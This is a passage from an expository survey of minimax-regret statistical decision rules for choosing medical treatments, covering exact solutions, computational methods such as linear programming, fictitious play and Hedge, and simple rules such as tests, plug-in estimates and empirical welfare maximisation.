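If m is high enough, the planner should act as if the trial represented everyone. Stoye's formula gives these thresholds:

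| Patients in the trial | Smallest share m at which the planner can ignore the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 50% |
| 9 or 10 | 71% |
| 99 or 100 | 89% |
| 999 or 1,000 | 96% |

The threshold rises because a larger trial has less sampling error, so the unrepresented patients account for more of the remaining uncertainty. Below the threshold, the planner randomises even when the trial favours one treatment, and the maximum regret is exactly (1 − m)/2. With m = 0.8, the maximum regret falls to 0.1 at the 25th patient, and adding more patients doesn't reduce it further. With m = 0.5, it is 0.25 for a trial of any size.

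If the planner knows only a range for m, the best rule uses the lowest value in that range. When that value is zero, the planner tosses a coin regardless of the data. Stoye concludes that maximin's tendency to ignore data may not be the best argument for preferring minimax regret. That seems right for this problem, although the remedy is often to justify a higher minimum for m.

The 2012 paper gives a similar solution for a trial that produces a normally distributed estimate of the difference between treatments, with standard error σ. Outcomes run from 0 to 1, and the difference among future patients may be up to b higher or lower than in the trial. If b is at most about 1.25σ, the planner picks the treatment that the estimate favours. If b is larger than that but less than 1, the planner adds random noise to the estimate before picking. For example, with σ = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the planner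 adopts the new treatment with probability about 0.79 when the estimate favours it by 0.1. If b is 1 or more, the planner ignores the estimate and tosses a fair coin.

Kohei Yata's *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) extends this to problems with many unknowns, such as combining trials from several places to choose a treatment for another. The data must be normally distributed with known variance, and the mean of the data and the welfare difference must be linear functions of the unknowns. The state space must be convex. It must also be symmetric, meaning that reversing the sign of every unknown gives another possible state. Yata finds the line between two opposite states on which the planner's problem is hardest, and the solution on that line also solves the whole problem. The planner takes a weighted sum of the data and adopts the new treatment if the sum is positive,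 again adding noise if the data leave too much unknown. The theorem doesn't apply when the planner is sure that the new treatment could do much good but little harm, because the state space is then not symmetric.

The solution may also not be unique. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that if the data leave enough unknown, infinitely many rules minimise maximum regret, and all of them sometimes randomise. This can happen in Stoye's game, where Nature's best strategy makes the data uninformative. Every rule is then a Bayes rule, so only the final check excludes any. Many rules can pass it, and Montiel Olea and colleagues find that two of them may behave very differently. They propose choosing the one that randomises least often, which they show is unique.

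### Other ways to count regret

Tetenov's 2012 solution lets the planner count regret from wrongly adopting the new treatment K times as much as regret from wrongly keeping the old one. If the estimate is normally distributed, the best rule is to adopt the new treatment when the estimate exceeds a cut-off that rises with K. Opocher reports that the usual 5 per cent test corresponds to a K of about 102, and a 1 per cent test to about 970. Few planners who use these tests would say that harm from a new treatment matters a hundred times as much as missing out on an equal benefit.

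Other changes remove the cut-off. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* considers a planner who can split the population and wants to minimise average squared regret, which penalises large losses more heavily. The least favourable prior still has two symmetric points, but the share of people who get the new treatment rises smoothly with the evidence. About 77 per cent get it if the estimate is half a standard error above zero, and about 92 per cent if it is one standard error above zero.

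Replacing average outcomes with a quantile can make the minimax regret criterion useless. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* proves that when both treatments are unknown, every rule then has the same maximum regret, equal to the whole range of outcomes. Suppose the planner cares only about whether the median outcome is a recovery, and the new treatment cures 50.1 per cent of patients while the old one cures 40 per cent. If the planner picks the old treatment in 2 per cent of trials, a patient's overall chance of recovery falls to 49.9 per cent, and the median outcome changes from recovery to failure. A planner who always adopts the new treatment keeps the median at recovery, but would get a median of failure if the two success rates were swapped.

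Adding a third treatment makes exact solutions much harder to find. In *A Note on Minimax Regret Rules with Multiple Treatments in Finite Samples* (2025), Chen and Guggenberger derive rules for only a few small samples, such as two patients and three treatments. Large-sample approximations give more general results. In *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* (2025), Joonhwi Joo proves that with J treatments, some least favourable prior puts all its weight on at most J states, though the planner still has to find those states, usually by computer. Joo also finds that the variances of the outcomes affect the best choice among three or more treatments, but not between two.

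## Finding an approximately best rule by computer

The exact solutions in the previous section cover few problems. For example, nobody has a formula for the minimax-regret rule when ten patients get one treatment, twenty get another, and both success rates are unknown. A computer can still get very close to that rule, and the same calculation often shows how close.

### A linear programme

The most direct method treats the probability of each action after each data set as an unknown. In the two-patient trial, let δ₀, δ₁ and δ₂ be the probabilities of adopting the new treatment after zero, one and two recoveries. The planner puts p on a grid, for example 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and looks for the smallest number t such that regret is at most t at every grid point. At p = 0.25, adopting is a mistake that costs 0.25, so the condition is

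0.25 × [0.5625δ₀ + 0.375δ₁ + 0.0625δ₂] ≤ t.

At p = 0.75, keeping is the mistake, and the condition is

0.25 × [0.0625(1 − δ₀) + 0.375(1 − δ₁) + 0.5625(1 − δ₂)] ≤ t.

Each grid point adds one such condition, and each δ must lie between 0 and 1. The unknowns are only multiplied by fixed numbers and added, so this is a linear programme. Standard software solves linear programmes with many thousands of unknowns.

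This problem is small enough to solve by hand. Averaging the two conditions gives 0.125 × (1 + 0.5δ₀ − 0.5δ₂) ≤ t. The left side has its minimum, 0.0625, at δ₀ = 0 and δ₂ = 1, so no rule can have a smaller t. Both conditions then hold at t = 0.0625 only if δ₁ is one half. The solution is the familiar rule that tosses a coin after a single recovery. The equal weights in this average are the least favourable prior, and software returns such weights along with the solution.

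The number of unknowns grows with the number of distinct data sets, which is far smaller than the number of rules. Suppose two treatments are each given to 300 patients, and each patient either recovers or doesn't. There are 301² = 90,601 possible pairs of recovery counts, so the programme has 90,601 unknown probabilities, plus t. The number of deterministic rules based on those counts has more than 27,000 digits.

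There can still be too many conditions. If each success rate can take 1,001 values, the grid has about a million states, and the programme needs about 91 billion coefficients, which take over 700 gigabytes to store in the usual format. Using a recent OpenAI result on matrix multiplication, Aradillas Fernández and colleagues estimate that the running time of the fastest known general method grows as roughly the 2.25th power of the problem's size. Doubling the numbers of unknowns and conditions would then multiply the time by almost five.

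Statisticians also use linear programming to design tests. The unknowns are the probabilities of rejecting the hypothesis, one for each possible data set. The programme maximises the chance of a correct rejection while limiting the Type I error under each distribution that fits the hypothesis. In *Approximate Least-Favorable Distributions and Nearly Optimal Tests via Stochastic Mirror Descent* (2025), Aradillas Fernández, Blanchet and colleagues trace this method to work by Krafft and Witting in 1967. If the data are continuous, there are infinitely many unknowns, so the statistician must either sort the data into bins or search for a prior instead of a rule.

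### Searching for the least favourable prior

Chamberlain (2000), in *Econometric Applications of Maxmin Expected Utility*, searches for the prior. For a finite list of states, the method works as follows:

1. Give each state a starting weight, with the weights adding up to one.
2. Find the Bayes rule for those weights, and calculate its average risk.
3. Shift weight towards states where that rule's risk is high, and repeat until the average stops rising.
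4. Check that the final rule's risk equals its maximum over the list in every state that has positive weight.

The search can't get stuck on a minor peak. For any fixed rule, average risk changes along a straight line as weight moves from one state to another. At each weight, the Bayes rule gives the lowest value on any of these lines, and these lowest values form a single hill. In the two-patient trial with p equal to 0.25 or 0.75, the lowest average regret is 0.025 when the weight on 0.75 is 0.1, rises to 0.044 at 0.3, and peaks at 0.0625 at 0.5.

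Ties can still lead software to return the wrong rule at that peak, because it could find the right prior but choose the cautious rule. Ties don't occur in estimation with squared-error loss, where the Bayes estimate is always the posterior average.

Chamberlain's application was an estimation problem of this kind. A researcher follows 100 people and wants to know how strongly a person's earnings in one year depend on their earnings the year before. The researcher also doesn't know how large the lasting differences between people are. With only two years of data after a starting year, it is hard to tell whether people keep earning a lot because each good year leads to another or because they have a permanent advantage.

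Chamberlain used a grid of 120 states (15 × 8) and simulated 8,000 data sets for each. The resulting estimator's root mean squared error, a measure of its typical error, was 0.115 in the worst grid state. The error was between 0.1149 and 0.1151 in all 46 states to which the prior gave more than negligible weight, so the check succeeded.

Between the grid points, the estimator's error rose only to 0.117. But the grid covered the measure of lasting differences only up to 1.4, and the measure can be any positive number. At some points beyond 1.4, the error exceeded 0.132, maximum likelihood's worst error anywhere. A researcher who can't rule out values that high would do better to use maximum likelihood. Its worst error is only about 15 per cent above 0.115, and apart from simulation error, no estimator can have a worst error below that.

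### Fictitious play

Fictitious play avoids the trouble with ties by averaging many Bayes rules instead of relying on the last one. George Brown proposed it, and Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that it converges when both sides have finitely many options. It treats the problem as a repeated game between the planner and nature:

1. The planner starts with any rule.
2. Nature picks the state in which the average of the planner's rules so far has the highest regret.
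3. The planner treats the record of nature's picks as a prior and finds a Bayes rule for it.
4. The planner adds that rule to the average, and the game returns to step 2.

The table shows six rounds for the two-patient trial, with p limited to 0.25 and 0.75. The planner starts with the cautious rule and chooses it whenever it ties with the lenient rule.

| Round | Rule added | Average rule's regret at p = 0.25 | Average rule's regret at p = 0.75 | Nature's pick | Lowest average regret against nature's picks so far |
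|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cautious | 0.016 | 0.109 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | Always adopt | 0.133 | 0.055 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | Cautious | 0.094 | 0.073 | 0.25 | 0.047 |
| 4 | Cautious | 0.074 | 0.082 | 0.75 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | Cautious | 0.0625 | 0.0875 | 0.75 | 0.053 |
| 6 | Lenient | 0.070 | 0.076 | 0.75 | 0.047 |

Each round gives an upper and a lower bound on the smallest possible maximum regret. The average rule's higher regret is an upper bound because the planner has a rule that achieves it. The last column is a lower bound because no rule can do better against that record. Neither bound improves steadily, so the planner should keep the lowest upper bound and the highest lower bound found so far. After six rounds, the smallest maximum regret must lie between 0.0625 and 0.076.

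*On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (Guggenberger and Huang, 2024) applies the method to trials of two treatments with unknown success rates. The planner's step is fast even though the number of rules is enormous, because the Bayes problem splits into a separate comparison for each data set. Nature's step is slower because the program calculates regret for about a million pairs of success rates on a grid.

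Their largest test with a reported error bound had 300 patients on each treatment. They used symmetry to cut the number of deterministic rules to about 10¹³⁶³⁷. After 2,000 rounds, which took 51 minutes on a desktop computer, they had a rule with a maximum regret of 0.006939. The exact minimum from Stoye's formula is 0.006940.

No rule's true maximum regret can be lower than the exact minimum. The computed figure is slightly too low because the program calculated regret only at grid points, and the peak can fall between them.

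Without Stoye's formula, Guggenberger and Huang would have known less about how accurate their answer was, because their two bounds were still 0.000271 apart at the end of the run, about 4 per cent of the regret itself. That gap is small enough for most purposes, but it is much weaker evidence of accuracy than the near-perfect match with the formula.

They also found that convergence depends on how the planner averages the rules. Robinson's version weights them all equally, so poor early rules affect the average for a long time. Guggenberger and Huang instead give the nth rule a weight of (5 + n)^−0.7 when they add it, which is about 0.04 for the hundredth rule instead of 0.01. With 60 patients per treatment, the maximum regret after 150 rounds was 0.0172 with equal weights and 0.0155 with the new weights, close to the exact value of 0.01553. Starting from a bad rule, with a maximum regret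 of 0.385, did little harm, since the new weights still reached 0.0156 after 150 rounds.

The method is most useful where no formula exists. With ten patients on one treatment and twenty on the other, a version of the empirical success rule has a maximum regret of 0.0376. Fictitious play finds a rule that lowers this to 0.0327, and the upper and lower bounds differ by a few millionths. The method also works for choosing among two new treatments and an old one with a known success rate. If the old treatment cures half of patients and each new one has 100 trial patients, the smallest maximum regret on the grid is between 0.01477 and 0.01483.

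The gain is larger when the planner knows something about how the treatments compare. Suppose the planner knows that the second treatment's success rate is between 0.9 and 1.2 times the first's, and the trial assigns five patients to each treatment. The empirical success rule, choosing the second treatment in a tie, has a maximum regret of 0.059, compared with 0.036 for the computed rule.

Some of the computed choices look odd. With five patients on the first treatment and ten on the second, the rule picks the second when one patient on the first recovers and none on the second does, which Guggenberger and Huang call counterintuitive. The rule probably picks the second because the assumption allows that treatment to be up to 20 per cent better but only 10 per cent worse, so one recovery is too little evidence to choose the first.

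### Reweighting a menu of rules

Fictitious play comes with no useful general limit on how many rounds it needs, and in some games it converges very slowly. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues propose a method called Hedge, which computer scientists already used for games and which has such a limit. The planner starts with a menu of I rules and may choose among them at random. Two other numbers are needed: M, an upper limit on the regret of any rule on the menu in any state, and ε, the error the planner will tolerate. The steps are:

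1. Give every rule on the menu the same weight.
2. Find the state in which the weighted mixture of rules has the highest regret.
3. Multiply each rule's weight by exp(−ηr), where r is that rule's own regret in this state and η = ε/M², then rescale the weights to add up to one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have run 2M² ln(I)/ε² times, rounded up.
5. Average the weights used in all the rounds, and choose a rule at random with these probabilities.

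For example, the menu in the two-patient trial could consist of "never adopt", the cautious rule and the lenient rule. With equal weights, the mixture has its largest regret at p = 1, where "never adopt" has a regret of 0.5 and the others have none. If M is 0.5 and ε is 0.05, then η is 0.2, and the weight of "never adopt" is multiplied by exp(−0.1), or about 0.905. After rescaling, the weight is 0.312, down from 0.333. The formula gives 220 rounds.

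The final mixture's maximum regret is at most ε above the lowest that any mixture of the menu can achieve. The proof compares Hedge with a planner who uses one fixed rule throughout. Averaged over T rounds, Hedge's regret exceeds that planner's by at most

ln(I)/(ηT) + ηM²/2.

The first term arises because Hedge starts without knowing which rules are good, and the second because it adjusts in steps of limited size. With the prescribed η and T, each is at most ε/2. Because the comparison holds for every fixed rule, it also holds for the best mixture, whose regret is at most the minimax value in every round. The worst-case regrets of Hedge's mixtures therefore average at most ε above that value. The worst-case regret of the averaged mixture is no higher than this average.

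For M = 1, I = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 5,527 rounds (2 × 6.908/0.0025, rounded up). A menu of a million rules needs only about twice as many, 11,053. Scoring those rules one by one would take a million searches for the worst state, whereas Hedge takes one search per round. Halving ε for more precision quadruples the number of rounds. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues point out that no method using the same kind of information can improve much on this number of rounds in general, apart from the factor ln(I).

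The planner has to choose ε with the size of the regret in mind. In the three-rule example, the best mixture has a maximum regret of 0.0625, so setting ε to 0.05 guarantees only a maximum regret of at most 0.1125. The cautious rule achieves 0.110 without any computing. Reducing ε to 0.005 lowers the guaranteed bound to 0.0675 but raises the number of rounds from 220 to 21,973.

Hedge often does much better than the formula requires. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues tested it on Stoye's problem, in which the effect of a treatment among future patients may differ from its effect in the trial by up to b. With a standard error of 1 and b = 3, the smallest possible maximum regret is exactly 1.5. Their menu had 501 rules, each of which adopts the treatment if the estimate exceeds a cut-off between −3 and 3. The best single rule has its cut-off at zero and a maximum regret of 1.744. For a tolerance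 of 0.15, the formula gives 9,974 rounds. Running them took about four minutes and produced a mixture with a maximum regret of 1.500158. The researchers could have stopped after two rounds if they had calculated upper and lower bounds as in fictitious play, because the bounds were already less than 0.15 apart.

### Choosing where to run a trial

Aradillas Fernández and colleagues also used Hedge to choose the site of a trial. In an earlier trial in Bangladesh, poor rural families were trained to receive money by phone from relatives working in Dhaka. Among families who used the service, the share who said the yearly hungry season was not a problem rose by 9.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.5. The trial took place only in Gaibandha district, and the question is whether a planner would have learned more about the rest of the country from a trial in another district.

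Each of the three rules on the menu is to run the trial in a different district and then introduce the training everywhere if the estimated effect is positive. A state specifies the true effect in every district. The researchers assume that districts with similar incomes, family sizes, migration and other recorded characteristics have similar effects, and they set a fixed limit on how fast the effect can change as those characteristics change.

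If the planner cares about one other district, the target, and it is most like Pabna, Hedge selects Pabna for the trial with a probability of 94 per cent. With five target districts, the probabilities are 73 per cent for Pabna, 23 per cent for Gaibandha and 4 per cent for Noakhali. With all 38 targets, Pabna still gets about 60 per cent. Giving each site an equal chance, a common idea of fairness in such designs, is generally not close to the best choice. At a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, the calculation took 7 seconds for one target and almost five minutes for 38.

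These figures depend on the solver finding the true worst state each time, and the researchers acknowledge that their guarantee does too. To find that state, the solver has to search over the effects in all the districts, and regret can have several peaks. It climbs to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest, and it has no way to check. If the researchers could show that the solver always came within some δ of the true maximum, the guarantee would still hold with an error of ε + δ, but they had no such δ.

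### Estimators trained against an opponent

For some problems, the planner can't list the data sets or write down a menu of sensible rules. Qiu and Luedtke (2020), in *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge*, consider a biologist who has recorded the species in one sample of animals and wants to predict how many new species a second sample would add. A state lists every species and its share of the population, and the number of species is unknown. The biologist has some prior knowledge but not enough to choose a single prior, so the method allows every prior that satisfies certain constraints, such as a range for the average of some quantity. It searches for the estimator with the lowest average loss under the worst of these priors.

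The estimator can be a neural network, a flexible formula with many adjustable numbers that turns the sample into a prediction. The computer first picks a finite set of states. It adjusts the network to reduce its loss under the worst allowed prior on those states, updating the prior as the network changes. It then adds more states and repeats. Because there are so many possible states, adding them purely at random could be very slow, so Qiu and Luedtke use a guided form of random sampling. They also suggest feeding the predictions of existing estimators into the network, so that the trained network is likely to be useful even if the computer doesn't find the best one.

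That caution is sensible because a neural network loses the single-hill property that protects the earlier methods. Choosing between two rules by a coin toss averages their regrets, but averaging the adjustable numbers of two networks produces a third network that may behave like neither. Training can therefore stop at a network that no small adjustment would improve, even though a very different one would do much better. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues note that the stopping points of such methods need not be close to minimax. When the computer can't calculate which small adjustments would help, Qiu and Luedtke instead use fictitious play over a collection of estimators, which restores the averaging.

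### How a computed answer can mislead

A grid leaves out some possible states, so the minimax regret computed on it is never above the true value and is usually below it. Even an exact solution for a limited menu of rules gives only an upper bound, since a rule outside the menu might do better. If the planner uses both a grid and a menu, the computed value may be too high or too low, because the two errors have opposite signs.

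A nearly least favourable prior can also lead to a poor rule. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues ran Hedge on Stoye's problem, this time reweighting 50,601 states while the planner answered with the best cut-off rule in each round. After 17,378 rounds and about 15 seconds, they had a prior under which the lowest average regret of any rule was 1.451, within their tolerance of the true 1.5. But the best rule for that prior, the cut-off at zero, had a maximum regret of 1.744. In this problem, every rule is a Bayes rule under the exact least favourable prior, so being one is little evidence of a low maximum regret. The planner can avoid a poor choice by choosing at random among all the rules used during the run. Here, that mixture had a maximum regret of 1.500036.

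The size of the grid is the most stubborn difficulty. With 1,001 values for each success rate, two unknown rates give about a million states and three give about a billion. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues compared the two methods on grids of these sizes, with Hedge reweighting the states:

| Trial | States on the grid | Rounds | Fictitious play: gap between bounds | Hedge: gap between bounds |
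|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two treatments, 10 and 20 patients | 1 million | 2,764 | 0.000002 in 20 seconds | 0.009 in 95 seconds |
| Three treatments, 5 patients each | 1 million | 2,770 | 0.0007 in 3 minutes | 0.015 in 10 minutes |
| Three treatments, 5 patients each | 1 billion | 20 | 0.086 in 7 minutes | 0.042 in 28 minutes |

For the three-treatment trial, the coarser grid was much more useful. It has 101 values for each rate, and fictitious play put the smallest maximum regret on it between 0.083 and 0.084. On the fine grid, the bounds from fictitious play were still 0.044 and 0.131 after 20 rounds. Ordinary Hedge also needed almost 17 gigabytes of memory there, because it stores a weight for every state. A version that recalculates the weights from earlier rounds needed 0.7 gigabytes. Neither method stops the number of states from growing rapidly with the number of unknowns, so a problem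 with six or seven unknowns will usually need a more efficient way to find the worst state than searching a grid.

Simulation adds a further error. If the computer chooses a rule because it did well on one set of artificial data, its score on those data will tend to be too good, so the planner should score the final rule again on fresh data. Some methods work even when the simulations used in the search are very noisy. For tests, the method of Aradillas Fernández and colleagues can use a single artificial data set from each distribution per round, but it then needs many more rounds, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. For a 5 per cent test of a hypothesis covering 1,000 distributions, with a tolerance of 0.05, their formula gives about four million rounds.

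### What certificate to demand

A computed rule should come with an upper and a lower bound on the smallest possible maximum regret. The upper bound is the highest regret, over the whole state space, of the exact rule the planner will use. The highest regret on the grid is enough only if there is a limit on how much regret can rise between grid points. In the two-patient trial, regret changes by at most 2 for each unit change in p. On a grid with steps of 0.001, every value of p is within 0.0005 of a grid point, so the true maximum is at most 0.001 above the highest regret on the grid. Guggenberger and Huang had not yet worked out such limits for their trials, so their published bounds apply to the grid. The close match with Stoye's formula suggests that the difference between the grid maximum and the true maximum is tiny in the trials compared, but it doesn't prove this for other trials.

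The lower bound is the lowest average regret that any rule could achieve under the prior the computer found. The bound remains valid when the computer uses a grid of states, because a prior on grid points is also a prior on the full state space. However, the minimisation must cover all rules, not just a menu of candidates. This is often easy because the Bayes problem splits into a separate choice of action for each possible set of data.

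The planner should then compare the gap between the bounds with the smallest maximum regret. A gap of 0.009 would be negligible if that regret were 0.5. But in the trial with 10 and 20 patients it is about 0.033, so with the same gap, a different rule might cut maximum regret by more than a quarter.

The upper bound is useful even if nobody can calculate a good lower bound, because the rule cannot lose more than that on average in any state, whether or not a better rule exists. A planner who would accept a maximum regret of 0.01 can stop searching after finding a rule that provably achieves it.

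## Searching only among simple rules

Most people who act on data run a test or calculate an estimate and act on the result, without searching for the best rule. Manski calls a rule inference-based if the planner first draws a conclusion about the true state and then chooses an action from that conclusion alone. He recommends scoring these rules by Wald's standard, over the whole state space. The planner still has to average over the data and find the worst case over the states, but only for a few candidate rules instead of all possible rules.

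A Bayes planner who can choose any rule loses nothing by acting on the posterior. A planner who uses minimax regret has no such general guarantee, and so has to evaluate each inference-based rule.

### Why planners act on published results

Manski (2019), in *Remarks on statistical inference for statistical decisions*, gives two reasons for studying inference-based rules. They are easy to handle when the full problem is too hard, and they are often necessary because planners usually see only what researchers publish, not the data. Wald, in contrast, imagined one person who sees the data and makes the decision.

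Much published research is meant for planners. Opocher examined 471 empirical papers published between 2015 and 2025 in five journals of the American Economic Association. Of these, 321 contained at least one policy recommendation, for a total of 517. Opocher has also written a software package that lets researchers report how well a recommendation performs.

A planner who sees only a coarse summary of the data can do much worse than one who sees the data itself. Suppose ten patients receive the new treatment, the old one cures half of patients, and the researchers publish only whether the new treatment passes a 5 per cent test, which requires nine or ten recoveries. A planner who adopts the new treatment only when it passes has a maximum regret of about 0.191. The planner can reduce this to about 0.138 by also adopting it 28 per cent of the time when it fails. A planner who knew the number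 of recoveries could reduce it to 0.027.

Researchers sometimes publish an accurate estimate of the wrong quantity. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* makes this criticism of the popular "local average treatment effect", the average effect among people whose treatment would change if some outside factor changed, such as their distance from a hospital. Researchers can often estimate this effect credibly, but a planner who must treat everyone also needs to know the effect on the rest of the population.

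### Tests

With two actions, every rule is formally a test. The rule sorts the possible data sets into those that lead to "keep" and those that lead to "adopt", and one can describe "keep" as accepting the hypothesis that the old treatment is at least as good. Even a simple majority rule is a test in this sense, and with 100 patients it wrongly rejects the hypothesis 46 per cent of the time when the treatments are equally good. A conventional tester would find that error rate unacceptable, although the error does not harm patients when the treatments are equally good.

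In Manski's earlier cancer example, patients live one year with the existing treatment and either a third of a year or five years with the new one. The conventional error rates led to a maximum regret of 4/5 of a year. Adopting the new treatment without any trial has a maximum regret of only 2/3 of a year, which is the loss if the new treatment is worse.

Swapping the two error rates cut maximum regret to 1/5 of a year, and other tests can reduce it further. If the test statistic follows a bell curve with the same spread in both states, the planner can move the cut-off until the two regrets are equal. The error rates are then about 23 per cent for wrongly adopting and 4 per cent for wrongly rejecting, and maximum regret is about 0.16 of a year.

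A planner with a prior might still prefer the conventional rates. In this example, they give higher average welfare than the swapped rates if the planner assigns a probability above 6/7 to the new treatment being worse. Some new treatments deserve that much doubt, but the convention applies the same rates to all of them.

Manski notes that the US Food and Drug Administration uses one-sided tests in drug approval to compare each new drug with an approved treatment or a placebo. A regulator may have reasons to be strict that the regret of a single decision doesn't include, such as discouraging companies from submitting weak drugs, but those reasons wouldn't imply that the significance level should be 5 per cent for every disease.

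Conventional tests are also poorly suited to choosing among more than two treatments. Manski's 2026 paper, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces part of the problem to an idea in the philosophy of science that researchers must accept or reject each hypothesis. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", and Manski proposes measuring it by regret. The planner can then choose a treatment without accepting any hypothesis about it.

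### Plug-in rules

A plug-in rule treats an estimate as if it were the truth. The planner uses the data ψ to estimate the state as s(ψ), then picks the action c with the highest welfare w(c, s(ψ)). Haavelmo warned in 1944 that such a "two-step" procedure "may not be very efficient", but he found the algebra of Wald's approach too heavy and used a plug-in rule in his own example. Manski traces the standard defence of using plug-in rules to a 1953 chapter by Koopmans and William Hood, who called estimates "raw materials" for solving many prediction problems.

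Researchers often justify a plug-in rule by showing that its estimate is consistent, meaning that it approaches the truth as the sample grows without limit. Consistency guarantees little about how the rule performs at any particular sample size. For example, a statistician could estimate the cure rate as zero in every trial with fewer than 1,000 patients and use the observed rate in larger trials. This estimate is consistent, but a planner who relied on it would never adopt a treatment after a trial of 145 patients.

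Manski gives a more realistic example. A patient has a sore throat, and a doctor must either prescribe an antibiotic now or wait for a test result. Waiting is worth 1 if the patient has no infection and 0 if there is one. The antibiotic is worth U in both cases, so the doctor should prescribe it if the probability of infection is above 1 − U. The doctor has data on one similar patient and estimates the probability as 1 if that patient was infected and 0 otherwise.

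The maximum regret of this plug-in rule is the larger of U²/4 and (1 − U)²/4. If U is 0.5, that is 1/16, much better than the 1/4 the doctor could get by tossing a coin. But if U is 0.9, it is about 0.20, compared with 0.1 for always prescribing. The estimate is right on average, but it is too noisy for a decision that depends on whether the probability is above 10 per cent. With data on two patients, the plug-in rule's maximum regret is still 0.108, and with three it falls to 0.069.

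Manski proposes applying consistency to regret. A rule is pointwise regret consistent if its regret goes to zero in each state as the sample grows, and uniformly regret consistent if its maximum regret across states does. The difference matters when some states require much larger samples to identify than others. Suppose the first m patients in a trial may be unlike future patients, and the planner knows no upper limit on m. For any given m, a majority rule works well if the trial is large enough, but m could exceed the number of patients in a trial of any size, so maximum regret never falls.

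Plug-in rules are also common in recent work on prediction. Dominitz and Manski study the maximum regret of a planner who predicts an uncertain event, such as an illness, from a person's characteristics and treats the prediction as correct. They observe that analysts generally haven't used Wald's theory to evaluate prediction models.

### Empirical success

The empirical success rule is a plug-in rule that treats each treatment's average outcome in the trial as its true average. In a balanced trial of two treatments, it is exactly the minimax-regret rule. For other trials, Manski and Tetenov derived a simple upper bound on its maximum regret. With K treatments, n patients on each, and outcomes that span a range of M, maximum regret is at most

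(2e)^(−1/2) × M(K − 1)n^(−1/2).

The bound comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, which limits how often averages of bounded outcomes fall far from their expected values. If the expected outcomes of two treatments differ by d, the rule picks the worse treatment with probability at most exp(−nd²/M²), so regret is at most d × exp(−nd²/M²). This bound is largest at d = M/√(2n), where it equals (2e)^(−1/2) × Mn^(−1/2). With K treatments, each of the K − 1 inferior ones adds at most this much regret.

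With two treatments, 145 patients on each and outcomes of 0 or 1, the bound is 0.429/√145, or about 0.036. The actual maximum regret is about 0.01, against 0.05 for the conventional test. The bound is loose because Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible distribution of outcomes. At d = 0.059, where the bound peaks, it allows a 61 per cent chance that the rule is wrong, but the actual chance is about 16 per cent if both cure rates are near one half.

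A planner who relied on the bound to guarantee a maximum regret of 0.01 would recruit 1,840 patients per treatment, although about 145 are enough. Choosing by the conventional test would take about 3,500 patients per treatment to bring the actual maximum regret down to 0.01.

For four or more treatments, another bound from Manski and Tetenov, M√(ln K)/√n, is tighter. With ten treatments and 145 patients on each, it gives 0.13, compared with 0.32 from the first formula.

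### Choosing from a limited set of policies

Patients differ, so a planner may want to apply the empirical success rule separately to groups such as the young and the old. Each group can then get a different treatment, but each comparison uses fewer patients. Splitting a trial with 145 patients per treatment into four equal groups raises the rule's maximum regret within each group from about 0.01 to about 0.02. Pooling the groups avoids this increase but gives everyone the same treatment, even if it helps some groups and harms others.

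Empirical welfare maximisation, which Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov proposed in 2018, limits the search to a list of acceptable policies. The list may reflect law, cost or the need for a policy that doctors can easily follow. The planner uses the trial to estimate average welfare under each policy and picks the one with the highest estimate.

Suppose a trial covers four equally common age groups, with 50 patients on each treatment in each group:

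| Age | Recovered on old treatment | Recovered on new treatment | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50% | 62% | +12 |
| 40 to 59 | 50% | 54% | +4 |
| 60 to 74 | 52% | 46% | −6 |
| 75 and over | 48% | 52% | +4 |

The planner will consider only policies that give the new treatment to everyone below some age. There are five of these, including giving it to nobody and giving it to everybody. Compared with giving everyone the old treatment, an age limit of 40 raises the estimated recovery rate by 3 points, a limit of 60 by 4 points, and a limit of 75 by 2.5 points, while giving everybody the new treatment raises it by 3.5 points. The planner therefore gives the new treatment to everyone under 60.

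Without the restriction, the planner could choose among 16 policies and would also give the new treatment to patients aged 75 and over, for an estimated gain of 5 points. But the 4-point difference in that group has a standard error of about 10 points, so it may well be noise. The restriction makes it harder for the planner to act on noise. If the difference is real, the restriction leads to one fewer recovery per hundred patients, even with a larger trial.

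Kitagawa and Tetenov measure regret against the best policy on the list. They prove that, if the list is not too rich, maximum regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, and that no other method can achieve a faster rate in the worst case. Opocher notes that such results usually assume that outcomes are bounded, that treatment doesn't depend on anything unobserved that affects outcomes, and that every kind of patient has a reasonable chance of receiving each treatment. Dominitz and Manski instead measure regret against the ideal choice for each person, whether or not any policy on the list would make it. A planner who drew up the list voluntarily should do the same, because regret measured against the best policy on the list leaves out the loss from choosing a poor list.

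### Predicting with missing outcomes

Surveys and trials are usually missing some outcomes. Analysts commonly average the outcomes that remain, as if the missing ones were similar. This is also a plug-in rule, and it can do badly if people with poor outcomes are the ones who drop out.

In 2017, Dominitz and Manski proposed a cautious alternative called the midpoint predictor. Suppose 80 per cent of patients report back and 60 per cent of them have recovered. If none of the missing patients recovered, the overall recovery rate is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and if all of them did, it is 0.68. The midpoint predictor is 0.58. Under squared-error loss, its regret is its mean squared error as an estimate of the true rate. If a known share v of the population reports back and the researcher observes K outcomes, maximum regret is

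¼[v²/K + (1 − v)²].

The term with K comes from sampling error, and the other term comes from the missing outcomes. With v = 0.8 and K = 100, maximum regret is 0.0116, and increasing K cannot bring it below 0.01.

When v is also unknown, the researcher can estimate it and calculate maximum regret by simulation. Manski reports results for both predictors for a sample of 100 people. In the last two columns, the recovery rates of observed and missing patients differ by at most 50 percentage points.

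| Share of outcomes observed | Midpoint, no assumption | Average of observed, no assumption | Midpoint, limited difference | Average of observed, limited difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
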